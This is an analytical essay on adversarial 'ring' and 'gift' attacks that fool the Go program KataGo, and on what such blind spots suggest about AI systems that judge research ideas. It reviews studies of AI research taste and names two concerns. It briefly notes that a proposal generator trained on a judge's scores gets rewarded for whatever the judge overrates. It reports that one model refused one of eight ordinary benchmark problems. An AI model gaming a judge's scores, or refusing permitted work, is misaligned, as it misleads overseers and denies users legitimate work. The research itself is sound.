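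Tseng and colleagues repeated the experiment on later networks in 2024. A retrained adversary won 65% of its games against the December 2023 network at 4,096 visits and 27% at 65,536. In February 2024, Wu added positions from this attack to KataGo's training. Tseng and colleagues responded with another adversary, which made KataGo build larger, oblong rings. This adversary won 75% of its games against the May 2024 network at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536.

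The table compares the cost of these adversaries. Each total includes the training of any earlier adversary that the new one started from.

| KataGo network | Adversary's training, in V100 days | Share of KataGo's training | Adversary's wins at 4,096 visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | 2,223 | 10% | 97% |
| May 2023 | 3,378 | 13% | 47% |
| December 2023 | 4,476 | 13% | 65% |
| May 2024 | 3,671 | 9% | 75% |

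The first share is lower than Wang and colleagues' figure of 14% because Tseng and colleagues later raised the estimate of how much computing was used to train KataGo. The attacks on the later networks used more computing in total than the original attack and won less often. However, the adversary that beat the May 2024 network started from the one that Wang and colleagues had retrained in 2023, so it needed only 293 additional days of computing, less than 1% of the amount used to train the network it beat.

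Pelrine copied the newer attacks by hand. According to *Positional adversarial training*, the attack on the December 2023 network failed more than 20 times before Pelrine won with it at 512 visits in May 2024. In the failed attempts, KataGo had responded to the danger in time. In the winning game, Pelrine first threatened to cut off and capture a tail of stones attached to the ring. KataGo gave up the tail but then played elsewhere instead of capturing part of the group inside the ring, which would have saved the ring. The larger rings were easier for a human to use, and with them Pelrine beat the same network at 4,096 visits in July 2024, on the third attempt.

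### The gift attack

Training on rings did not prevent a different kind of error. Tseng and colleagues trained one adversary from an early version of the original that had not yet learned to use rings, so it was freer to find another weakness. It found the gift attack, in which KataGo gives away two stones and the superko rule prevents it from capturing one in return. In 2024, this adversary won 91% of its games against KataGo's December 2023 network at 512 visits, well above the roughly 64 visits at which that network becomes superhuman. Training the adversary took 6% as much compute as training KataGo.

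The gift attack works much worse at high visit counts, and humans find it hard to copy. Pelrine beat the network with it in March 2024 when KataGo played without search, but several attempts at 256 and 512 visits failed. Pelrine could set up the right shapes, but KataGo did not offer the stones. *Positional adversarial training* suggests that the attack needs a delicate balance across the whole board. No other move can look much more valuable than the gift, and the search must not spend enough visits on that area to find the disaster that follows.

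Wu added positions from this attack to KataGo's training in February 2024 as well.

### Nine rounds of attack and defence

KataGo's developers respond to an attack after someone has found it. Tseng and colleagues tried to anticipate attacks by alternating attack and defence until no effective attack remained. They started with the June 2022 network and the original adversary. In each round, they trained KataGo with 18% of its games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself, until its win rate against that adversary stopped rising. They then retrained the adversary against the improved network. They completed nine rounds by January 2024 and published the conference version of their paper in 2025.

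In every round, KataGo quickly learned to beat its current adversary in more than 95% of games at 256 visits, and it kept its defences against earlier adversaries. But its win rate rarely reached 100%, even though these opponents were otherwise very weak players. The ninth adversary, which trained for longer than the others, then won 59% of its games against the final network at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. Training this adversary and all its predecessors took 26% as much computing as training the network.

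All the adversaries in the nine rounds attacked rings. They varied the ring's size and location, and especially the shape of the small group inside it. A human player would hardly notice the differences, and the defence is always to capture the group inside before the opponent captures the ring. But the network did not carry over what it had learned against one variant to the next.

Tseng and colleagues also trained a new adversary against the final network, without using any networks from the earlier rounds. Like the gift adversary, it started from a version that did not yet use rings, but it learned to attack them. It won 81% of its games at 512 visits, after training with less than 5% of the computing used to train the network. At 4,096 visits it won only 4%, and further training did not improve this. Another adversary, which started from the original ring attack, won 91% at 512 visits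 and also failed at high visit counts.

The defence therefore helped. The original adversary had quickly learned to beat the June 2022 network at high visit counts, while these two new adversaries could not do the same to the final network. The ninth adversary shows that the network still misjudged some rings even with deep search, but finding them took much longer training.

The nine rounds also made KataGo weaker at ordinary Go. The defended network lost 66% of games to the June 2022 network it descended from when both used 4,096 visits, a gap of about 115 Elo points. Wu's training uses a much smaller share of ring positions, partly to avoid weakening ordinary play.

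### A program with a different architecture

Tseng and colleagues' transformer program also misjudges rings. They finished training it in January 2024, after 563 V100 days, far less than KataGo's training took. *Vision transformer*, another page on the project's website, gives the program's Elo rating as 3,877 with 32,768 visits per move, about the level of the best human. The program won two of three games against professionals and lost the other after going wrong in the Flying Dagger corner sequence. KataGo had learned to handle that sequence from hand-made positions, which the transformer's training did not include.

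The original adversary had never trained against a transformer, yet it won 2.5% of its games against this one at 512 visits. After further training, it won 78% at 65,536 visits. The adversary used more than four times as much computing in total as the transformer, but its further training alone took 409 days, less than the transformer's training. Pelrine also beat the transformer with a ring attack at 65,536 visits.

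Because the transformer was weaker than KataGo and had trained for much less time, this result doesn't show how a transformer of KataGo's strength would do.

### Are the defences catching up?

There is a reasonable case that more training can remove the error. Once an attack is known, KataGo can learn to beat it with little computing. In the nine rounds, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to defend against them. Wang and colleagues found that the adversary needed more computing to gain each percentage point of win rate against a network that had trained on rings. They thought that much more of this training might eventually make KataGo impractical to exploit. Tseng and colleagues suggest that a large enough collection of attacks might protect a Go program completely. They recommend research into faster ways of finding attacks, since this was the slowest part of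 their method.

The argument that more training won't remove the error is that the network had to relearn the defence for each new variant of the attack. Tseng and colleagues propose a test called human robustness. A program fails if, at any point in a game, a person of ordinary skill could take over without hindsight and consistently do much better. None of the defended programs passed, because an amateur can defend against all of these attacks almost every time.

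The results at different visit counts also suggest that the error remains. Between 4,096 and 65,536 visits, KataGo gained about 70 Elo points per doubling of visits against the adversary for the December 2023 network, 37 against the one for the May 2024 network and 30 against the ninth adversary in the series. These gains are far less than the 150 to 250 points that a doubling adds in ordinary play. However, KataGo gained about 270 points per doubling against the fresh adversary that won 81% at 512 visits and 4% at 4,096. More search can therefore correct some of the remaining errors easily, but not those that the strongest adversaries exploit.

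Win rates alone don't show how much of the error remains, because they depend on the adversary's training as well as on the network. The adversaries' win rates at 4,096 visits rose from 47% to 65% to 75% as KataGo trained on more ring positions. But the adversaries had also trained for different lengths of time and in different ways, so the rise doesn't show that KataGo's training made it worse. A failed attack is similarly weak evidence of safety. In three of the nine rounds, the new adversary did poorly against the network it had trained to beat, which could have looked like a successful defence. The ninth adversary then beat all three of those networks. Tseng and colleagues concluded that the networks had been no more robust than the final one and that the earlier adversaries had got stuck in training.

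The results up to 2024 suggest that training on examples reduces the number of rings that KataGo misjudges but doesn't teach it a rule that works for all of them. One reason may be that an adversary gains little by searching for a second weakness once it has found one that wins. Each round of training then gives KataGo many examples of one variant and few of the others.

Other training methods might expose the program to more variety. In population-based training, a program plays against many opponents with different strategies, some of which might attack rings. DeepMind's DeepNash uses a method that approximates an unexploitable strategy in Stratego, a board game with hidden pieces. Tseng and colleagues recommend trying both approaches in Go. They also suggest letting a program update itself while an opponent learns to exploit it. All the adversaries here trained against frozen networks,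 so KataGo could not learn from its losses as a human player would.

### KataGo in 2025 and 2026

KataGo has improved considerably since these tests. In an interview that Go Magic published on 23 March 2026, Wu says it now correctly judges the "vast majority" of ring positions it used to get wrong. He still considers the problem unsolved, because the network can fail when a large enough ring is part of an unusual capturing race. He gives no error rate, and the interview may have taken place some time before publication.

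Wu describes a similar experience with 9-by-9 boards in Go Magic's interview. He trained a network for several months on that board size alone, including on many positions that KataGo had misjudged. The network improved a lot, but many of its evaluations were still questionable.

The networks are also new. According to KataGo's training log, strong new models appeared in March and April 2026, and the first official support for transformers came on 29 July. Self-play began switching to transformers in late August, and by autumn the strongest network with a reliable rating was a transformer. Wu's team wrote in September that training problems were probably still holding the transformers back.

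These ratings don't show whether the new networks can withstand a ring attack, because they come only from games between KataGo networks. The most recent network with a published attack result appears to be the one from May 2024. It had 18 blocks, and a larger, stronger series with 28 blocks had begun to appear the same month.

KataGo lost a prominent match in 2026, but not to this attack. 강 (2026) reported in *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승* that Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, won the deciding game in Seoul on 21 July by 11.5 points after losing the first game badly. Shin had a two-stone head start and apparently won by ordinary play, so the match provides little evidence of how KataGo now judges rings. A direct test would be to retrain an existing adversary against a 2026 network and measure the adversary's win rate at several visit counts.

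## What should carry over from Go to judging research ideas?

A Go program learns under much better conditions than any researcher and still develops blind spots, so learned research taste may well have them too. The strength of this inference depends on how closely taste resembles a value network in the ways that cause the errors. Several people have compared the two, mostly to explain how AI systems might learn to do research.

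### Who compares taste with a value network

In the May 2026 interview by Dwarkesh Patel, Jang proposed that automated scientists practice on Go. An AI system would predict how much a change to the training method will improve a Go program, or what win rate the finished program will reach. It would then do the work, and the program's games would show whether the prediction was right. Jang hoped that judgment learned this way would transfer to fields such as robotics and biology, where results take longer, and he cited DeepMind, whose researchers worked on games before they built language models. Patel doubted this, since people had blamed Google's slow start in language models on its attachment to older methods, and Jang agreed that "the jury's still out". DeepMind's example also concerns human researchers, so it is weak evidence about whether a trained network's judgment would transfer.

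*AlphaGo, Search, and Automated AI Research*, a post on a personal blog, compares Go and research more directly, describing automated research as a tree search with hypotheses as nodes and experimental runs as branches. The value function, which is what a value network computes, is then a mixture of benchmark scores, "experiment taste" and other judgment.

*What a Chess Engine Knows About Taste*, an essay by a mathematician, describes mathematical taste as the ability to predict which questions and concepts will be worth further work, an ability learned from experience and hard to put fully into words. Strong chess players discard most moves before they calculate anything, and the essay describes taste as filtering mathematical questions in the same way.

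People also often describe taste as a learned sense of how much an experiment will teach them. This differs from predicting success, because a failed experiment can teach a lot. A value network predicts only who will win. The closest thing to curiosity in a Go program is the bonus its search gives to moves it has rarely visited.

Ilya Sutskever, who helped create the language model GPT-3, discussed value functions and research taste separately on the Dwarkesh Podcast in November 2025. He described a value function as a way to learn from a mistake before the final result. For example, a system that finds a mathematical approach unpromising after a thousand steps can immediately learn to avoid it. He described taste in his own work as a sense of beauty and simplicity combined with ideas taken correctly from the brain.

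### The argument

The blind spots of Go programs suggest a more worrying use of the comparison:

1. Go offers a learner exact rules, practically unlimited games and a certain result for each game.
2. Value networks that learn under these conditions still fail on some rare kinds of position, and fail confidently.
3. Research offers fewer outcomes, which arrive more slowly and are harder to interpret.
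4. Novel directions are by definition rare in the record of past research.
5. Learned research taste should therefore be least reliable on novel directions, and the judge's confidence should not reveal this.

The argument extends a finding from Go, the easier case, to judging research, the harder one. It is weaker wherever research is easier than Go, and it gives no estimate of how often learned research judgment will fail.

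### Are the conditions in Go really better?

Self-play in Go is worse than experiments in research at exposing mistaken beliefs. The result of a self-play game is certain, but both players have the same blind spots, so the games can seem to confirm an error. The outcome of a chemical reaction doesn't depend on what the chemist believes, so a chemist who wrongly expects it to work will see it fail.

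Some feedback in research is less independent. A laboratory may give its favourite direction the best people and the most computing, and the direction may succeed partly for that reason. Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, retell an extreme case of a prediction causing its own success. An early twentieth-century physician often sensed which patients on a ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues with unwashed hands, which infected them. An AI system that learned taste from reviewers' scores or citation counts would face a milder version of this problem, because it would be learning what other researchers believe.

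The difference in quantity clearly favours Go. KataGo learned from millions of games, while a scientist might finish 150 projects in a career. Each project's success or failure also carries little information. Patel made a similar point in the interview with Jang about AI systems that learn by trial and error. If a project succeeds with probability p, its outcome carries on average this many bits:

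H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

A project's success or failure provides at most one bit of information about whether the idea was good, and only when the two outcomes are equally likely. If one project in 20 succeeds, the average is 0.29 bits. Misleading results also reduce the information. If success and failure are equally likely but a bug or bad luck reverses the apparent result in one project out of five, each outcome provides only 0.28 bits, so 150 projects would provide about 42 bits.

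These figures are too pessimistic in some ways. A failed experiment leaves measurements and logs that may show why it failed, and scientists learn from colleagues and papers. A language model can read far more papers than any person. But researchers publish successes much more often than failures, so the literature is a poor guide to how often a kind of idea fails.

It is also hard to tell a bad idea from a good one with a faulty implementation. Sutskever said that a belief in how things have to be "sustains you when the experiments contradict you", because an undiscovered bug may be causing the contradiction. This helps when the belief is right, but when it is wrong, it leads researchers to dismiss evidence that should change their minds. Jang gave deep learning as an example of an idea that needed decades of faith while others called it a bad idea. A learner graded on yearly results would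 have received mostly discouraging feedback about it.

Unlike the rules of Go, lessons from research can also go out of date. Jang suspects that some methods that sped up KataGo's training matter much less on newer graphics processors. A judge that learned correctly from the old results could still misjudge the next proposal.

The gap between Go and research is narrower in some fields. Kahneman and Klein cite an earlier review of the professions that found real expertise among physicists and mathematicians, as well as chess masters. A proof can settle whether a mathematical statement is true, but it may take decades to find out whether a new definition is fruitful. Mathematicians therefore get much better feedback on some judgments than on others.

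### Does novelty by itself make a judge unreliable?

Nearly every position in the middle of a Go game is new to KataGo, and it evaluates most of them very well, so novelty alone doesn't cause blind spots. KataGo fails when a rule that worked on almost all its training positions stops working, and training gave it too little reason to learn a better one. Learned research taste will probably also do well on many new ideas and fail on those where a rule it relies on stops working.

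It is hard to know in advance which ideas those are. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) note in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* that novel approaches usually recombine existing knowledge in unprecedented ways. A judge may therefore misjudge a new idea even when all its parts are familiar. In Go, the network has seen millions of stones with liberties next to them, and only the closed loop makes a ring unusual.

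Combining ideas can also cause trouble in AI research. Patel told Jang of rumours that training runs at some AI laboratories had failed because individually good ideas interacted badly. Jang added that methods for saving computing power often overlap, so combining two gives less than the sum of their benefits. A judge that had learned the value of each method separately would overrate the combination. This evidence is second-hand, but research taste could plausibly fail this way on an idea whose parts all look promising.

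KataGo estimated its chance of winning at over 99% in games it lost, which shows only that a learned judge can be confidently wrong. Kahneman and Klein give a reason to expect the same of people. They report that confidence often depends on how well the available information fits together rather than on its quality, so evidence that is both flimsy and repetitive tends to produce too much confidence. A proposal for a novel direction can be very consistent, since there are few past results to contradict it.

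The prediction about confidence is even less certain than the one about accuracy, because a judge may detect that a proposal is unusual and lower its confidence. KataGo was not trained to do this, but a research judge could be.

### Nature is not an adversary

KataGo rarely lost to rings until an opponent was trained to produce them. Choosing research ideas by their scores also makes a judge's blind spots matter more, even though no opponent designs research problems to exploit them. An idea can get a high score because it is good or because the judge has overrated it, and large overestimates are most common where the judge's errors are largest.

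Suppose, with invented numbers, that a judge scores 1,000 research proposals, 950 of a familiar kind and 50 unfamiliar. In both groups, the true values have the same mean and a standard deviation of 0.1. The judge's errors average zero in both groups, but their standard deviation is 0.1 for familiar proposals and 0.5 for unfamiliar ones. True values and errors are independent and normally distributed. A laboratory funds every proposal that scores at least 0.4 above the mean.

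1. A score is the true value plus the error, so the two variances add. The standard deviation of the scores is √(0.1² + 0.1²) ≈ 0.14 for familiar proposals and √(0.1² + 0.5²) ≈ 0.51 for unfamiliar ones.
2. The threshold of 0.4 is 2.83 standard deviations above the mean for familiar proposals and only 0.78 for unfamiliar ones. About 0.23% of the familiar proposals and 21.6% of the unfamiliar ones pass it.
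3. That gives 950 × 0.0023 ≈ 2.2 familiar proposals and 50 × 0.216 ≈ 10.8 unfamiliar ones, so about 11 of the 13 funded proposals are unfamiliar.
4. The funded proposals score on average 0.44 above the mean if they are familiar and 0.69 if they are unfamiliar.
5. The share of a score that reflects true value is the variance of the true values divided by the variance of the scores. This is 0.01/0.02 = 50% for familiar proposals and 0.01/0.26 ≈ 3.8% for unfamiliar ones.
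6. The funded familiar proposals are therefore truly about 0.44 × 0.5 = 0.22 better than average, and the unfamiliar ones about 0.69 × 0.038 ≈ 0.03 better.

The laboratory expects the 13 projects it funds to be 0.65 better than average, but they turn out to be 0.06 better. Most of them are unfamiliar proposals, which made up 5% of the pool. Nobody tried to deceive the judge, and its errors were overestimates as often as underestimates.

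Decision analysts call this kind of disappointment the optimizer's curse. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, traces the term to a 2006 paper by James Smith and Robert Winkler. The usual correction shrinks a score more when its error is likely to be larger. To apply it, the laboratory must know that the judge is less accurate on unfamiliar proposals, and it can't learn this from the judge's confidence if the judge sounds equally sure about familiar and unfamiliar ones.

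Stricter selection can lower the quality of what is selected. With a threshold of 0.2, the laboratory would fund about 92 proposals, mostly familiar, and their true quality would be 0.11 above average. Raising the threshold to 0.4 reduces that advantage to 0.06, because hardly any familiar proposals score that high. Denrell, Liu and Le Mens found the same pattern in *When More Selection is Worse*, using a simple model in which performance is skill plus noise. As selection continues, the average skill of the survivors can first rise and then fall. This matters for research because selection is often severe. Boudreau and colleagues cite an estimate that executives must manage more than 3,000 ideas, on average, for each commercial success.

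The size of the effect depends on the invented numbers. If the errors on unfamiliar proposals had a standard deviation of 0.2, the laboratory would fund only about four proposals. Two of them would be unfamiliar, with a true value 0.10 above average. The example also assumes that the true values of unfamiliar ideas vary no more than those of familiar ones. If they varied three times as widely and the standard deviation of the errors stayed at 0.5, the funded unfamiliar proposals would be about 0.20 better than average, almost as good as the familiar ones. Someone who believes that unfamiliar ideas include much larger successes therefore has good reason to accept more of the judge's mistakes.

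Picking the best of 1,000 existing proposals is still a much weaker test than training an adversary against KataGo for the equivalent of six years. The difference shrinks if an AI system generates the proposals and learns from the judge's scores. The system would then get a reward for whatever the judge overrates, much as KataGo's adversary did, even if its designers wanted only good ideas.

### Good ideas that score too low

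A judge can also make the opposite error and score good unfamiliar ideas so low that nobody tries them. Suppose its errors have a standard deviation of 0.1 on unfamiliar proposals, the same as on familiar ones, but it also takes 0.3 off every unfamiliar proposal because it looks strange. An unfamiliar proposal would then have to score 0.7 before the deduction to pass the threshold of 0.4. That is almost five standard deviations above the mean, so practically none of the 50 would pass.

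Boudreau and colleagues found signs of both errors in a real grant competition at an American medical school. Each of 142 researchers evaluated 15 randomly assigned proposals from a pool of 150 on endocrine-related disease, which produced 2,130 evaluations. Evaluators and applicants were anonymous to each other. Scores rose slightly with novelty at first, but highly novel proposals got lower scores. Evaluators also gave lower scores to proposals close to their own expertise. Differences in this closeness accounted for 1.1 points on a ten-point scale.

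The two results concern different kinds of unfamiliarity. A proposal may be ordinary in its field but unfamiliar to a particular evaluator, who then misses some of its flaws and scores it too high. Boudreau and colleagues think specialists gave lower scores because they noticed more problems. A highly novel proposal is unfamiliar to everyone, and they suggest that evaluators misunderstand ideas outside the established way of thinking. The effect of expertise is well supported because they assigned evaluators at random, but they could not randomize novelty, and they acknowledge that highly novel proposals may really be worse on average.

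An idea is more likely to be overrated when only a specialist can see what is wrong with it, or when a laboratory picks it from a large pool because it scored near the top. A judge that rewards resemblance to past successes is more likely to underrate good ideas that look different. An idea may also never reach the judge, just as Leela Zero's search almost never examined the ladder escape.

Underrating an idea is harder to discover than overrating one. When a laboratory funds an overrated idea, the project fails and the judge can learn from it, as long as nobody blames the failure on a bug. Rejecting an underrated idea usually produces no result to learn from. Boudreau and colleagues cite evidence that applicants abandon between a third and a half of rejected proposals, along with the associated research.

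Correcting for the optimizer's curse can make this worse. In the example with 1,000 proposals, the correction multiplies an unfamiliar proposal's score by 0.038 and a familiar one's by 0.5. To match a familiar proposal that scored 0.4, an unfamiliar one would need to score 5.2, about ten standard deviations above the mean. Even a judge whose unreliability was measured exactly would therefore fund almost no unfamiliar proposals. Each rejection would be reasonable given the information available, but the judge would never learn to score unfamiliar proposals better, because almost none of them would produce results to learn from.

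### Can a language model reason its way past a bad first impression?

KataGo's value network produces its estimate in a single pass, without explicit reasoning. A language model can write out an argument, look for counterexamples and revise its conclusion. It can also apply a general principle to a case unlike any it has seen, as people do when someone explains why a ring of stones is in danger.

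This difference is important, but KataGo also checks its initial judgments by searching. The search often doesn't help because it relies on the same network. A model's reasoning has a similar weakness if the model's judgment of what is promising determines which possible problems it examines and when it stops.

Jang's experience suggests that this happens. He worked mostly with Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, which didn't check whether a line of work still made sense. He often had to find faults in the computing setup himself by asking Claude the right question, and Claude could then find the cause. Claude could evidently reason about these faults but hadn't looked for them. This is one person's report on models that newer ones have since replaced, and Jang expected that more capable models might solve the problem.

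Reasoning helps most when the model can check a step without relying on its sense of what is promising. KataGo's ladder solver is a check of this kind. In research, a calculation may show that a proposed device would violate a physical limit, or a small experiment may contradict a key assumption. A model can often check parts of a research proposal this way, but it usually can't check whether a direction will still be producing results in ten years. Patel observed that in 2015 no automatic procedure could have picked out a paper on scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to its size and training, as more important than any other paper with a plot in it.

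### Is a good average enough?

A Go player can lose the whole game by misjudging one large group, but a laboratory that backs a bad idea usually loses only what it spent on that project. For routine decisions, a laboratory may therefore not need a judge that is reliable in the worst case. If the judge chooses well among hundreds of small experiments, a few confident mistakes matter little.

The objection is weaker when a few ideas account for most of the value. Daniel and Todd report in *How much does performance differ between people?* that the top 0.5% of companies funded by the start-up investor Y Combinator make up more than two thirds of the total market value. Suppose the value of research ideas were equally concentrated. A judge that was right about 199 ideas out of 200 would be 99.5% accurate, but could lose two thirds of the value by rejecting the remaining one. Start-ups are not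 research projects, and the figure doesn't show that the most valuable ideas are also the most novel. Still, average accuracy is a poor measure of a judge's usefulness if its errors fall on the ideas that matter most.

The judge's average accuracy also depends on which ideas it evaluates. In the illustration with 1,000 proposals, the judge is accurate on 95% of the pool, but the laboratory mostly funds proposals from the other 5%. Accuracy on past proposals also becomes less relevant if the judge's success leads people to use it on more adventurous ones.

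### Do human experts have the same problem?

If human taste also fails on novel directions, the argument from Go gives no special reason to distrust AI judgment. Kahneman and Klein provide good evidence that it does. Kahneman had studied errors of intuition, and Klein had studied the successes of experts such as firefighters and nurses. They expected to disagree, but both concluded that an expert's intuition deserves trust only if the environment contains reliable cues about what will happen and the expert has had enough practice, with quick and clear feedback, to learn those cues.

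A firefighter who senses that a building will collapse usually meets both conditions, while a stock picker meets neither because prices already reflect public information. Kahneman and Klein also mention firefighters in a skyscraper whose heat shielding has suffered unexpected damage. There are still physical warning signs before a collapse, but these firefighters have had no chance to learn them for that kind of fire. An experienced scientist judging a novel research direction is in a similar position.

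A scientist may learn within days whether an experiment was well designed, but wait years to learn whether a research direction was worthwhile. Research judgment therefore probably consists of several skills of unequal quality. Kahneman and Klein call such a mixture fractionated expertise and consider it normal in professional work. They warn that it leads to overconfidence, because neither experts nor observers can easily tell where the real skill ends. While serving in the Israeli army, Kahneman felt sure he could tell which officer candidates would do well. Statistics from the training school showed that his assessments were almost worthless, but he still felt certain of them.

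Some writers name chess as one of the few activities in which a master never meets a genuinely new challenge. The ring attack on Go programs showed that even a board game can contain positions outside an expert's competence, and research surely contains more such challenges.

People may still cope better with novelty than AI systems do. According to Kahneman and Klein, real experts can often recognise an abnormal situation, as when a physician notices that a patient fits no familiar diagnosis and starts a deliberate search. Weather forecasters and engineers typically refuse to judge matters outside their competence. Sutskever said in 2025 that AI models "generalize dramatically worse than people" and that the human value function is very robust, with a few exceptions such as addiction. That was a broad opinion about the models of the time, but it is consistent with Go, where people learn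 to defend rings much more easily than KataGo does.

A scientific community also contains people with different tastes, so an idea that most experts reject may still find a supporter, as deep learning did. AI judges may vary less in taste. Sutskever says that language models from different companies are similar because they are trained on largely the same data. If several models share a blind spot for that reason, their agreement about a proposal is weak evidence that they are right.

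On the other hand, a machine that has learned from different experience can correct human blind spots. *What a Chess Engine Knows About Taste* describes how AlphaZero revived sacrifices that chess masters had long dismissed as unsound, and how leading players then changed their own judgment. The essay calls this "the most hopeful data point I know". But AlphaZero had already tried those sacrifices in an enormous number of games against itself and learned from the results, which an AI system can't do with a research direction that nobody has pursued.

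## How well do AI systems judge research ideas, familiar and new?

The best AI systems now choose experiments on well-defined problems more efficiently than human experts do. Language models trained on past outcomes can often tell which of two published ideas did better, though results are weaker in some tests on later work and other fields. Most models agree with researchers about fresh proposals only about as often as they would by chance. This fits the prediction from Go that learned judgment should be least reliable on novel directions. However, the studies use different criteria for a right answer, and few include ideas of a really new kind.

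### Choosing experiments on a fixed problem

The ideas closest to past work are experiments on a problem that someone else has defined. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested 20 language models on eight such problems from AI development, including selecting training data for a language model and modeling human preferences. Success is measured by a score on test data that the model never sees.

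To separate judgment from programming skill, Jaffe and Sherburn have the model describe each experiment in words. A second AI system, the same in every run, writes the code, runs it and reports the result. The model then designs its next experiment, and continues until it has used 40 hours on one graphics processor or 120 hours have passed. The 24 human experts worked under the same limits, without AI help in designing experiments or interpreting results. At least two experts attempted each problem, and the model is compared with the best attempt.

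The main measure is:

compute multiplier = computing time the expert needed / computing time the model needed

The multiplier is the expert's time divided by the model's time to reach the same score, which is the final score of whichever did worse. If the expert took all 40 hours to reach a score that the model reached in 20, the multiplier is 2. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, averaged 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37) across seven of the eight problems, having refused to work on the other. Its runs cost about $280 each, compared with about $9,100 for an expert's.

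Real research seldom has such an exact measure of success, so on four of the problems Jaffe and Sherburn also withheld the scoring rule and the data for checking progress. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four problems, neither drop is statistically significant, and Jaffe and Sherburn did not test the best model this way. The experts had the scoring rule, so the lower figures understate how the models would compare with experts who lacked it.

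Both models responded by building their own tests to measure their progress in almost every run. Opus 5.0 often used public data similar to what it guessed was in the hidden test. Opus 4.5 mostly set aside some of its own training data, and the resulting scores often predicted the real ones poorly.

The models succeeded without inventing anything. Jaffe and Sherburn sorted 540 submissions by 18 models into four classes:

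- **Tuned:** a known recipe, perhaps with adjusted settings.
- **Composed:** a new combination of known parts.
- **Modified:** a solution in which at least one known part has a changed structure.
- **Invented:** a solution with at least one part that does not exist in the literature.

None of the 540 was classed as invented, and neither were any of about 1,600 further experiments from the most successful runs. None of the experts' submissions was either; 20% were classed as tuned, 72% as composed and 8% as modified. A language model with web access assigned the classes, and it may have been too strict about what counted as invented. But with 40 hours of computing, combining known methods was probably the sensible choice for anyone. The multiplier of 2.3 is therefore weak evidence of how well a model would judge an invented method.

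The same study includes a more direct test of foresight. Models had to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from 120 of the runs, given a description of the experiment and the results of earlier ones in the same run. The measure was:

scaled error = |predicted score − actual score| / average change between successive scores earlier in the run

If scores in a run had typically changed by two points and the prediction was off by one, the scaled error would be 0.5. Always repeating the last score gives an average error of 0.608. A perfect forecaster would still have an error of at least about 0.211, because the same experiment gives slightly different results each time. The best models have closed half of the gap between these two errors, which puts their error at about 0.41. Jaffe and Sherburn extrapolate that future models will close 90% of it by October 2030. Models can thus partly predict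 the next result in a series, but they had at least two earlier results to work from, which a novel direction does not offer.

The experts remained better at judging whether a result was more than chance. In the runs that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest experts first measured how much results varied by chance, then ignored improvements smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1, another leading model, rarely repeated an experiment to check its result.

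### Judges that learned from past outcomes

Other researchers have trained language models on how published ideas fared, much as a value network learns from the results of finished games. For *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) assembled 720,341 pairs of papers from the same field and period, with one paper in each pair cited much more than the other. The model reads both titles and abstracts and predicts which paper has more citations.

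Language models often favour whichever option comes first, so Tong and colleagues presented each pair in both orders and marked an answer correct only if it was right both times. Under this rule, guessing at random each time would score 25%, while choosing a paper at random and keeping that choice in both orders would score 50%.

Their best judge, a version of the open model Qwen3 with 30 billion parameters, improved from 69.7% before training to 82.7%, slightly better than the much larger GPT-5.4 at 81.6%. It scored 83.1% on papers from 2025, which appeared after the training papers, so the later date did not visibly lower its score. But four of the five versions of Qwen2.5, an older model family, scored about seven points lower on the 2025 papers than on the main test, perhaps because their general knowledge was less up to date.

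To test unfamiliar fields, Tong and colleagues trained separate judges on computer science alone. The table gives their accuracy on physics papers.

| Model | No training | Computer science only | All fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 30 billion parameters | 64.4% | 70.9% | 81.2% |
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion parameters | 60.3% | 79.1% | 79.4% |

The Qwen3 judge improved less than half as much from training on computer science alone as from training on all fields, while the Qwen2.5 judge improved almost as much. Evidently, many of the same things attract citations in different fields. This is good evidence that learned judgment can carry over to a new subject, but weaker evidence about new kinds of ideas, because a physics paper can be routine and the models' earlier training probably included a lot of physics.

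Citations may also be a poor guide to the ideas that matter most here. Papers from 2025 had little time to collect them, so citation counts favour work that others could use at once. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that some papers receive few citations at first but become highly influential later.

They then used a smaller judge to train a model that proposes ideas. Other language models preferred its proposals to those of the untrained model in 81.5% of comparisons. Nobody carried out the proposals, so they may be better ideas or only more appealing to AI judges. Training a system on a judge's scores is likely to produce both kinds of proposal.

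AI judgment can also be compared with journals' decisions. In *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, Gong, Li and Zhou (2026) reduced articles from eight disciplines to short pitches that gave only the research question and the theory. Their models predicted which of four prestige tiers each article's journal belonged to, so guessing would score 25%. The best model's score in each field ranged from 55.0% in public administration to 85.5% in psychology.

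In management, the best model reached 59.2%. A panel of 48 journal editors and editorial board members reached 41.6% by majority vote, not counting ties, and 11 leading general-purpose models averaged 31.1%. The comparison with the editors favours the model somewhat, because it was trained on thousands of examples labelled with these exact tiers.

Accuracy fell more clearly here as the ideas became less familiar. A model trained on management articles from 2015 to 2020 scored 46.7% on articles published after June 2025, while one trained on more recent data scored 58.3%. The first model placed about 50% too many articles in the top tier, which suggests that standards had risen. Its training set was also about a quarter smaller, so the age of the data may not explain the whole difference.

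Performance fell further when the models were tested on a different field. Models trained only on management averaged between 32% and 38% on the other seven disciplines, while models trained on those disciplines averaged between 58% and 65%. Most of what the models learned about management therefore didn't help them in other fields. Gong and colleagues also warn that such models may inherit journals' preference for incremental work. They cite the grant competition in which Boudreau and colleagues found that highly novel proposals received lower scores.

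The results on confidence are more encouraging. In every field, the trained models were more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones, whereas the Go failures would predict equal confidence in both. The most confident tenth of their answers was right 94.6% of the time on average. GPT-5.5 without this training was overconfident, much like KataGo with a doomed ring. It was right 32.4% of the time, and its confidence exceeded its accuracy by an average of 63 percentage points, which implies a typical confidence of about 95%. Training on outcomes can thus make confidence informative within a field, but these figures don't show that a trained judge would become less confident on an unfamiliar kind of idea.

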